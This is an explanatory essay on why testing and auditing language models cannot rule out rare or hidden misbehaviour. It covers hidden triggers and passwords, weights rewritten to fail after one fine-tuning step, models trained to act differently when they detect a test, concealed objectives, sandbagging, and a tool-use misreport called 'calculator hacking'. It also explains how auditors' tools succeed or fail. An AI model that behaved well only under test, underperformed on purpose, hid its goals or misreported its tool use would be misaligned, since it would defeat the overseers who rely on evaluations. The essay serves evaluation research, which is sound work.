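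Developers can test language models faster than flight computers because they can run thousands of copies at once and each answer takes seconds. A billion tests are therefore expensive but possible. A person or a program must still judge the billion answers, and the tests must still resemble actual use.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make tests resemble actual use by replaying past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed the last answer from users' conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write another. Automated graders then counted how often the new answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers compared these predicted rates with the rates in actual use.

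OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across several releases, the typical prediction of a misbehaviour rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Using real conversations also made it harder for models to recognise the test. For the newest model in the study, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but it was more useful for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by at least half.

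The largest error for that model concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved. More samples would not have corrected it, because the testers were sampling from a system slightly different from the real one. The 3/n rule accounts only for random sampling error.

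OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that rate would occur almost 5,000 times daily.

### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how wrong a tester's estimate of a model's average loss in deployment can be when the test inputs don't match those in deployment. He compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same outputs except on certain inputs, called triggers. Triggers make up at most a share ε of test inputs but at least a share δ of deployment inputs. Each trigger adds an expected loss of L, on a scale from 0 to 1.

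The unsafe model does not have to be deceptive. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its developers rarely tested in snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly.

A passive tester draws m inputs at random from the test population. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of them is a trigger. The two models then produce identical results, so the tester must give the same estimate for both. But their true losses differ by at least δL, so any estimate is wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them. Srivastava's proof loses a factor of two along the way and gives a worst-case expected error of at least

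(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose triggers make up one in a million test inputs but half of deployment inputs, and the loss on a trigger is the maximum. Then ε = 0.000001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1. After 100,000 tests, (1 − ε)^m is about 0.905, and the expected error is at least 0.11 for one of the two models. Detecting a trigger with probability 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/ε tests. For 95% detection (η = 0.05), that is about three million tests, the same number the rule of three gives.

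In practice, finding a trigger would not show how common triggers will be in deployment. The error bound shrinks as m grows because Srivastava fixes the two candidate models, and with them δ, in advance. A real tester who sees one failure in a million tests doesn't know whether triggers will be as common in deployment as in the tests or half a million times as common. To find out, she would have to work out what the trigger is and how often users will supply it.

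### Testers who choose their own inputs

A tester with black-box access can also choose inputs instead of drawing them at random. For example, the car's testers could drive it to a snowy region. Srivastava proves in a second theorem that the worst-case expected error for such adaptive testers is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). In the example above, this bound is about 0.0000002, roughly 500,000 times smaller than the passive bound.

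The bound is small because the deployment risk is small. Srivastava places the triggers at random, so every input the tester picks has the same probability ε of being one. An input from deployment therefore also has probability ε of being a trigger, on average. A tester who made no queries and declared every model safe would be wrong by only about εL, as Srivastava acknowledges in his remarks on the proof. He nonetheless claims in the abstract that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate deployment risk when few triggers are expected during testing. For adaptive testers, this theorem establishes only an error of order ε.

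A large risk can stay hidden from an adaptive tester if someone in deployment knows something she doesn't. Srivastava attributes this to limits on computation and proves it with a cryptographic construction, but a secret 300-bit password that triggers misbehaviour when it appears in the prompt is enough to hide the risk. Anyone who knows the password can trigger the misbehaviour every time, but no amount of computing power helps the tester guess it, just as queries could not find a single 1 hidden among a circuit's 2^300 inputs. A trigger such as snow is different because testers can think of it. An adaptive tester's success therefore depends mostly on whether she could guess the trigger, which Srivastava's ε doesn't measure.

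Srivastava also argues that white-box access overcomes the barrier. In his third setting, the tester has a probe that detects from the model's internals whether an input is a trigger. He proves that 18 ln(12/η)/(γ²e²) samples from testing and as many from deployment are enough, where e is the error the tester will tolerate, 1 − η is the confidence level, and γ measures the probe's quality from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). With a good probe (γ = 0.9), an error of at most 0.05 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 49,000 samples from each.

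The samples from deployment matter more here than the probe does. Srivastava's definition gives them to the white-box tester but not to the black-box tester. Anyone who has deployment inputs can run the model on them and average the losses. By a standard inequality that Srivastava also uses, about 740 runs give the same accuracy and confidence without the probe. The comparison therefore shows the value of knowing how people will use a system. Access to the internals may also help, for instance by revealing a trigger that nobody has supplied yet, but this theorem does not show that.

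### Machines with memory

A system with memory can respond differently to the same input depending on what came before, so testers have to try sequences of inputs. In 1956, Edward Moore analysed this problem for machines with a finite number of internal states, where each input moves the machine from one state to another. He proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment with only black-box access, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but different results in a further one.

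This result no longer applies if the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 described a method that uses such a limit to test a machine against a specification. It applies when the specification has n states, the real machine has at most m, there are k possible inputs, and the experimenter can reset the machine.

1. Find input sequences that reach every state in the specification, and try every possible input from each one.
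2. Follow each of these with every possible sequence of up to m − n more inputs, in case the machine has extra states.
3. After each sequence, apply a set of further inputs that tells the specified states apart, to check that the machine ended up in the right one.

If every output matches and the limit m is correct, the machine behaves as specified on all sequences, including ones the tester never tried. Black-box access is then enough to verify the machine. The number of test sequences grows roughly as n² × k^(m − n + 1), so allowing for one more hidden state multiplies it by k.

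No testing method avoids this growth in the worst case. Suppose a machine has two buttons and a light that should always be green. A correct machine needs only one state, but a faulty one with m states could turn the light red after a secret sequence of m presses, using its states to record how much of the sequence has been entered. To rule out such a fault in a machine with up to ten states, a tester has to try all 1,024 sequences of ten presses. For up to 40 states, the number of sequences rises to about a trillion.

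For a language model that reads one of 100,000 possible tokens at a time, four states are enough to hide a four-token code among 10^20 possibilities. An agent that can store 100 bits of notes has up to 2^100 states, so this limit is correct but too large to be useful for testing. A network that keeps nothing between requests has only one state in this sense, but each complete prompt then counts as a single input, and there are too many possible prompts to test them all.

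### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Because pass-or-fail results give so little information about rare failures, some researchers try to learn more from each test. A language model can answer the same query in many ways, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only refusals may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the highest elicitation probabilities tend to grow predictably as the number of queries increases.

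To illustrate the extrapolation with made-up numbers, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will reach 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will reach about 1.7%. The forecast is then that a deployment with 100,000 queries will include one that produces the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although the test may have contained no failures. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

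One test of such forecasting used queries asking Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, the figure was 72%. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

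In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword from the model's output probabilities, which requires grey-box access. A tester who sees only text has to sample each query repeatedly. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment with 100 to 500 answers per query, and the forecasts remained accurate. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they assumed that test queries and deployment queries come from the same population. Attackers who adapt to the model would violate that assumption.

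Testing one answer per request can miss many of the harmful requests that a model will sometimes comply with. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers from it for each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

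Sampling on this scale takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. For instance, if a harmful answer is 10,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and it generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting does. It requires the model's weights, and it works poorly if the unsafe version doesn't produce the same kinds of harm as the original. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts more of the sampling towards partial answers that seem likely to turn harmful. This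 method also relies on the model's internals to identify those answers.

An accurate estimate of how often a model responds harmfully to one wording of a request may be of little use for predicting its response to another. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million attempts when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For an ordinary rewording of the request, they estimated 19%. They could still predict the highest risk in a large set of rewordings from a sample of 30% of them, but this meant extrapolating to a set only about twice as large as the sample.

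*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often rare behaviour occurs using only prompts and answers. It looks for excessively long answers and, like Parulekar and Liu, approaches the rare cases in stages and multiplies the proportions from each stage. Suppose 10% of prompts produce answers longer than 1,000 tokens, 10% of those exceed 3,000, and 10% of those exceed 8,000. Then one prompt in 1,000 produces an answer longer than 8,000 tokens. At each stage, the method makes small changes to the prompts that produced the longest answers and keeps the new prompts whose answers stay above the current threshold, so it quickly reaches behaviour that random prompts would seldom produce. It needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights are secret.

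The resulting probabilities apply to prompts that the method builds from random numbers with a helper language model. Eshra and colleagues say these probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Using a different helper model changes the population of prompts and can greatly change the probability.

Climbing in stages also works only when the behaviour varies by degree. An answer of 3,000 tokens is a step towards one of 8,000, but a prompt with 299 of a password's 300 bits correct may get the same harmless answer as any other prompt. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues have the same limitation, because the most dangerous queries in a test contain no information about a password that none of them includes.

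## Properties that input-output behaviour does not determine

A tester who had tried every possible input would know exactly what function a network computes. She still could not predict how further training would change the network, because two networks that give the same output for every input can respond differently to the same training. This matters because developers and their customers often train models further after testing them. She also might not be able to tell what goals the network has, because very different goals can lead to the same behaviour.

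### Identical networks that train differently

Take a small network with inputs p and q, two hidden neurons that only add and multiply, and one output y. We can write it in two ways:

- In the plain version, h₁ = p, h₂ = q and y = h₁.
- In the rewritten version, h₁ = p + 3q, h₂ = q and y = h₁ − 3h₂.

The 3q cancels in the rewritten version, so both versions give y = p for every input, and no query can tell them apart.

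Each version now takes one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, which shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The training example has p = 1, q = 0 and a desired output of 2. The error is half the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs, and the step size is 0.1.

| | Output for p = 1, q = 0 | Output for p = 0, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
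| Both versions before training | 1 | 0 |
| Plain version after training | 1.21 | 0 |
| Rewritten version after training | 2.11 | 0.3 |

In the rewritten version, the training step raises the weight that y gives to h₁ from 1 to 1.1 but leaves the weight on h₂ at −3, so the 3q no longer cancels. If a rule forbids a positive output for p = 0, q = 1, both versions satisfy it before training, but only the plain one does afterwards. Using 30 instead of 3 would make the rewritten version's output for that input 3 after training, so whoever writes the network can choose the size of the violation.

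Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, generalise this trick. If a network has two consecutive linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, we can replace these with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ for any invertible matrix A. The two changes cancel, so the outputs stay the same. They prove that if a model stays aligned after a training step, then under mild conditions it can be rewritten so that its current outputs are unchanged but it produces a chosen forbidden output after that step. One condition is that the model makes some error on the training data, since otherwise the step changes nothing. The data can be harmless and unrelated to the forbidden behaviour.

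No amount of querying can therefore certify that a model will stay aligned after an update. In the proof, the number of forbidden outputs that one update step can release grows in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, so larger networks can hide more of them.

The proof uses a simplified setting. It approximates the model with a plain multilayer network, splits the last layer into two linear ones, and trains only those two. Ordinary ReLU neurons allow a more limited rewriting. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged but changes how it trains.

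Two networks with the same outputs can differ in whether they stay aligned after this training step. Staying aligned after the step is therefore not a semantic property, and Rice's theorem does not cover it. A tester can check it by carrying out the step and testing the resulting network, which requires white-box access or grey-box access that includes fine-tuning. With white-box access, the tester could also undo any rewriting of this kind by multiplying the two linear layers together and splitting the product again in a standard way.

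### One harmless training step

Bakman and colleagues also made "fragile" versions of two open-weight language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. These versions pass ordinary tests but misbehave after a single training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The tests measured how often the models responded safely to harmful AdvBench requests, how often they answered trivia correctly, and how much they revealed of invented authors' private details. Each cell gives the result before and after the step.

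| Model | Safe responses | Correct trivia answers | Privacy leakage (0 is none, 1 is complete) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 97.5% → 97.3% | 58.8% → 58.2% | 0 → 0 |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4% → 8.5% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 0 → 1 |
| Mistral, ordinary | 85.2% → 80.9% | 63.5% → 67.2% | 0.125 → 0.15 |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% → 4.4% | 61.4% → 12.6% | 0 → 1 |

The trivia scores are meant to measure honesty. A lower score could also mean that a model has lost knowledge, so Bakman and colleagues support their interpretation with examples of dishonest answers.

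The training data made a large difference. The fragile Llama gave safe responses to 9.4% of the AdvBench requests after a fine-tuning step on other Alpaca examples, and to 22.3% after a step on Dolly, a different general collection. After a step on mathematical word problems, it still gave safe responses to 92.3%. A tester who fine-tuned only on mathematics would have found almost nothing wrong. Fine-tuning checks a model only against the updates the tester tries, and she may not know what data a customer will use. Step size matters too. With a step one tenth as large, Bakman and colleagues could not produce a model that passed the tests beforehand and failed them afterwards.

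Unlike the two versions of the small network, the fragile language models are not exact copies of the ordinary ones, so a thorough enough test might tell them apart without any fine-tuning. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds a fragile model can train it to do well on any fixed benchmark. This answers the objection well for published benchmarks, but less well for testers who write new questions. They do not claim that normal training produces such extreme fragility, but milder forms do occur. They cite work in which overtraining on just ten harmless examples broke a model's safeguards.

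### Models that behave well only when tested

A model can also pass tests by responding to signs that it is being tested. Suppose every bridge in a robot's tests has guardrails, but only half the bridges it later encounters have them. A robot that crosses carefully when there are guardrails and otherwise takes a dangerous shortcut will have the same test record as a robot that is always careful. The two robots compute different functions, and a single test on a bridge without guardrails could reveal the difference.

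The formal argument that testing cannot distinguish such systems assumes that the tester sees behaviour in only a limited set of situations, that the model can respond to some signal associated with being tested, and that two of the models the tester considers possible behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. Any test result is equally likely under both models, so the results give no evidence for one over the other.

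The third assumption is very close to the conclusion. The argument does not apply to a tester who can rule out one of the two models on other grounds, such as evidence from the weights, or who widens the tests to include a situation in which the models differ.

Testers can also limit the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use by making tests resemble actual use. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the model receives an input from a test or from a customer. If the input carries no information about its source, the model must behave the same on average in both cases. One bit would reveal the source completely. By a standard inequality, if the input carries at most 0.007 bits, the probability of any particular kind of output can differ between tests and use by at most about 10 percentage points. This bound is useful for common misbehaviour but not for rare failures, because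 guaranteeing a difference of at most one in a million would require the input to carry less than a trillionth of a bit.

It is easy to deliberately train a model to behave differently in evaluation and deployment. After fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples, Llama-3.2-3B output the label "refuse" when its system prompt (the instructions placed before a user's message) contained an announcement of evaluation, and "comply" when it contained an announcement of deployment. The model gave the correct label every time on new requests, but in only 15.9% of 2,880 trials when the announcements were reworded without changing their meaning. In those trials, two thirds of its outputs contained neither label, and it output "comply" only once.

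The model had apparently learned to react to particular phrases rather than to the idea of being tested. A tester who could write the system prompt could have exposed the switch by saying there that the model was deployed. The demonstration shows that such models can exist, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces them.

### Arvan's argument from finite evidence

Any finite body of evidence fits infinitely many hypotheses. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, Arvan (2025) concludes from this that nobody can reliably establish what a language model has learned. He compares a model that tells humans the truth with one that does so only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lies to achieve its goals. All evidence from before that date fits both models. The date has passed without an AI takeover, but the evidence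 so far also fits a model that would start lying at a later date.

Arvan believes that studying a model's internals does not help, because researchers can observe them, like the model's behaviour, in only a tiny share of possible situations. He infers that people can make AI behave acceptably only in the way they make one another do so, through police, military force and social incentives.

This argument proves too much, because it applies to induction in general, as Nelson Goodman showed with the word "grue". An object is grue if it is first examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations alone do not show that an emerald first examined after that date will be green. Likewise, all the evidence that a bridge is sound is consistent with its collapsing next Tuesday, yet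 engineers can still have good reasons to trust the bridge.

Arvan's remedy, using police and incentives to control AI, has the same problem. The evidence that policing deters crime also fits the hypothesis that it will do so only until 2030. If finite evidence can never support a prediction, nobody has reason to expect the remedy to work.

Arvan has also argued that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because infinitely more misaligned functions fit the evidence. But the number of hypotheses does not determine their total probability. If someone assigns a probability of 1 in 2^(n + 10) to the hypothesis that a model will turn against people on the nth day from now, the probabilities of these infinitely many hypotheses add up to only 1 in 1,024.

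In his example, he also overlooks that a network with fixed weights has no clock. Its behaviour can depend on the date only if something in the input indicates the date, so a tester with black-box access can enter a later one. Faking convincing evidence that the model has gained power over humanity would be much harder.

Bound propagation provides evidence from the weights without sampling situations. Nobody has used it to prove that a large language model behaves well, but that is a practical limit and does not follow from Arvan's argument.

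His better argument is that a system, unlike a bridge, can have a motive to delay failure. A system that can plan, and whose goals its developers would reject, has a reason to behave well until they can no longer correct it. This makes delayed misbehaviour a more serious hypothesis than "grue". Whether a particular model has such goals is an empirical question, and the general point about induction does not help to answer it.

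### Simplicity and the history of training

People prefer "green" to "grue" partly because it is simpler. A similar preference would count against a model that tells the truth until a certain date, because describing that rule requires specifying the date and what happens afterwards.

This preference for simpler rules is weaker than it looks. Suppose each extra bit in a rule's description halves its probability. Specifying one day between now and 2100 takes about 15 bits, which makes a rule with any particular date roughly 30,000 times less probable. But there are about 27,000 such days, so having to specify the date hardly reduces the total probability that the model will switch behaviour on one of them. The rule must also describe the switch itself and the behaviour that follows, but this may take few extra bits in a model that already represents dates, tests and human oversight.

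Knowing how a developer trained a model can be more informative. A model is very unlikely to contain a 300-bit password that somebody else knows unless someone put it there, and an auditor who can inspect the training data and code has a chance of finding out. Bakman and colleagues also made their fragile models on purpose, so evidence that nobody did something similar is evidence against extreme fragility.

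The training record is less helpful when the signal is something a model could pick up on its own, such as a lack of supervision. If two functions agree on all the training data, training rewards them equally. An auditor then needs to know which one this kind of training tends to produce, and cannot determine that from clean data alone.

### Inferring a goal from complete behaviour

Even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour is not enough to determine its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that an observer knows an agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation. They were studying how machines could learn human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

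They divide the explanation of a policy into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. A pair is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π. For a mouse that always runs to the cheese, at least four pairs are compatible:

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses its moves |
|---|---|
| To reach the cheese | It picks the best route |
| To avoid the cheese | It always picks the worst option by its own standard |
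| Nothing | It follows fixed habits |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | It picks the move it likes most at each moment |

Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because an agent's planner might ignore the reward and produce that policy. More observation cannot identify the reward function, because the ambiguity remains even when the observer knows everything the agent will do.

It seems natural to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they show that this does not solve the problem:

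1. Take the simplest pair compatible with the policy. A short piece of code that applies its planner to its reward gives the policy.
2. From the policy, another short piece of code constructs the pair "wants nothing, follows fixed habits".
3. This empty explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one.
4. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes little code and leaves the behaviour unchanged, so "wants the cheese and plans well" is about as simple as "hates the cheese and plans as badly as possible".

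The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, because somebody could design one in which the correct explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations of human behaviour are considerably more complex than the empty ones. They give examples of details that a full account of human planning would have to include. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

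Because of these ambiguities, an assistant that acts on its estimate of what somebody wants could serve that person badly. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals and ways of planning are reasonable, and that observation alone cannot supply them. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want.

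Even if we know everything a mouse will do now, whether it loves or hates cheese matters if the mouse changes. If they became better at planning, a mouse that loves cheese would still run towards it, while one that hates cheese would start to run away. Similarly, developers who plan to make an AI system more capable need to know more than its present behaviour. They can also look for evidence that an observer of human behaviour lacks, such as whether the weights compute a value for each option and then select the highest. This would require a mechanistic definition of a goal, which is difficult to give.

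### When a short test is enough

Brown and colleagues' short preference test is only for rational robots, which never plan badly, so it avoids the ambiguity between wanting something and planning badly. In the proof that the test works, an aligned robot must rank one action above another wherever the first is best by the person's values and the second is worse. Because the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each such requirement is a linear inequality on the robot's weights, and a robot that satisfies all of them is aligned. Many of the inequalities follow from others, so the tester needs to check only the rest.

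In one example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a goal. The person's reward function gives 50 points for the green goal square, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue square, which is water. The tester only has to ask whether the robot would rather go to the goal than visit more white squares, and whether it would rather cross white squares than blue ones. Any rational robot whose preferences match the person's on both questions is aligned in this environment. A robot with a reward of zero everywhere fails the test because it has no preference on either question.

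A tester cannot verify alignment exactly by watching single actions, because the robot might be acting at random. If one of four actions is correct, such a robot passes ten queries about once in a million attempts, and more queries never reduce that chance to zero. This obstacle comes from seeing only samples of the robot's behaviour. In a world with finitely many states, a tester who could see the probability of every action in every state could verify alignment without knowing the robot's reward.

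Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially designed environments can be enough to verify approximate alignment in infinitely many others. The tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it. The other environments may differ in their actions and consequences but must have the same states and the same reward function for the person.

In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one of them had only six questions. A small pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

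Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. They point out that a neural network could learn complex features, and that an approximate match might still be useful. It is at least as doubtful that a language model's answers reflect the reward function it will later act on. A model that recognises the test and aims to pass it could answer both questions about the grid correctly and then head for the water.

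## Experiments with deliberately planted hidden behaviours

When an audit finds nothing, researchers usually can't tell whether there was anything to find. So they deliberately train a hidden trait into a model and ask other people, or other AI models, to discover it. Because the researchers know what the trait is, they can count how often auditors find it with each level of access. In an auditing game, the auditors aren't told what the trait is or how the model acquired it.

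Auditors who receive a model's weights often also receive its training data or permission to fine-tune it, so any of the three could explain their success.

### Weights and training data together

Samuel Marks and colleagues described the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the hidden objective of scoring well with reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. The language model first learned from invented documents that reward models overrate certain features, such as chocolate in recipes, and then practised exploiting some of these flaws. Further training taught it to conceal the objective.

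Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only black-box access. This is modest evidence that the extra access helped, because if access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the black-box team one time in four by chance.

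The game doesn't show which kind of access mattered. A team with the training data could find the documents about reward models by searching it, without examining the weights. Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as support for interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. But they contrast teams that had interpretability tools with a team "denied data access", so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the data.

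Auditors in the later experiments had no training data. This makes the effect of having the weights easier to see, but it means the evidence for the value of training data comes only from this one game.

### Weights alone

Sheshadri and colleagues automated the search for hidden behaviours and ran it more than 11,000 times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained four versions for each behaviour, two on sample conversations and two on invented documents describing it. One of each pair received stronger training against revealing the behaviour. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as the auditor. It could chat with the altered model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

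Several of the black-box tools change the form of the input. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion, the model continues raw text that isn't part of a conversation. A model trained to withhold information when replying as an assistant may reveal it in these formats.

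The white-box tools read or change activations. The logit lens shows which tokens a middle layer's activations would predict. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, each with a description. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations, such as one associated with honesty.

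| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

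Black-box tools did best, but only when a helper model supplied them with varied prompts. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. No tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

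Individual cases show the same pattern. An auditor that could only chat with one model recognised its hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. The auditor succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle, but text completion and prefilling with a helper each reached 15. Another model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. No white-box tool helped the auditor recognise this, but user sampling with a helper succeeded in 15 of 16 audits on one version of the model and 14 on another, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

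The auditor caused some of the failures. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, it never used it. With honesty steering, it followed false leads because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. A more capable auditor might learn more from the same white-box tools.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, also found that the value of white-box tools depends on the trait. They audited 163 medical language models, each with one of three planted biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. All three white-box tools helped an automated auditor find the racial bias. But honesty steering lowered the auditor's score for a bias about patients' age by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Black-box audits worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79).

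### Eliciting secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues found that prefilling worked especially well. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information but deny having it. One gave hints about a secret word, another obeyed an encoded instruction, and the third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender. A small language model then had to guess the secret.

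When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling led to success rates above 90% for the encoded instruction and for the user's gender, where guessing alone gives 50%. White-box tools also helped in these two settings, but less. For the secret word, almost no method worked, although prefilling did better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

White-box tools are particularly weak on direct questions, because a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret in its activations. On ordinary questions, where the model had to draw on its secret, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues also applied the tools to the original models, before they were trained on the secrets. These readings didn't help, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could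 already partly decode. The useful signal therefore came mostly from the planted secret rather than from general information about the topic.

In these studies, "black-box" access includes methods that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. Cywiński and colleagues call sampling from a half-written user message a non-standard form of access. A developer could offer both this and prefilling without revealing any weights.

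### Small models that queries can describe

Queries were even more successful on models with few inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict outcomes for stroke patients from 25 clinical facts. They also made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a jump in their predictions at an arbitrary value, such as a certain age. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, using only the audited model's predictions.

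GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A program that Liu and Yang wrote with the three kinds of flaw in mind found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also wrote formulas to imitate each model. For two neural networks without flaws, the formulas reproduced 94.7% of the variation in the outputs when GPT-6 Astra had no access to the weights and 95.1% when it did. Liu and Yang did not test whether access to the weights would help it find the flaws.

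The audits also produced many false alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failures were real irregularities that were too small to pass the test, but 15% of the 1,089 reported problems were not in the model.

These flaws were also common enough that queries could trigger them. Each underestimated subgroup made up 6% to 13% of the training patients, whereas a flaw that required a secret password would affect almost nobody.

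### Permission to fine-tune

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute that tested what fine-tuning adds. A team of auditors had to identify models that sandbag, meaning they do worse on a test than they could. Two of the five models, called Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the input contained a password. The other three were benign, though two had odd habits that the game's designers added to mislead the auditors.

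The auditors first had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but not train the models. They judged one of the five models correctly. They missed Cedar, which imitated a weaker model, and suspected all three benign models. They put the chance that a model called Yew was sandbagging at 95%, although it was a copy of the model they had been given as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing.

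Next, the auditors had 80 person-hours in which they could also fine-tune the models. They took a stronger model's correct answer to one test question and repeatedly trained Cedar on it. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, and the auditors raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. Two of their five final judgements were correct, fewer than the 2.5 that coin flips would average.

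Lack of time was part of the problem. The auditors never trained Oak on the computer-security test where it underperformed. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password restored only 13 points, so the training had probably taught Oak new skills as well as bringing out those it already had. One benign model gained 10 points on a science test after similar training, and the auditors continued to suspect it.

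Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. This may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know what a model can do. But fine-tuning requires a correct answer to train on, which should come from the test in question. Training on other tests revealed Cedar's broad underperformance but was little use against a model like Oak, which underperformed on only one test. Taylor and colleagues add that password-controlled models may be easier to restore than models that underperform without being made to.

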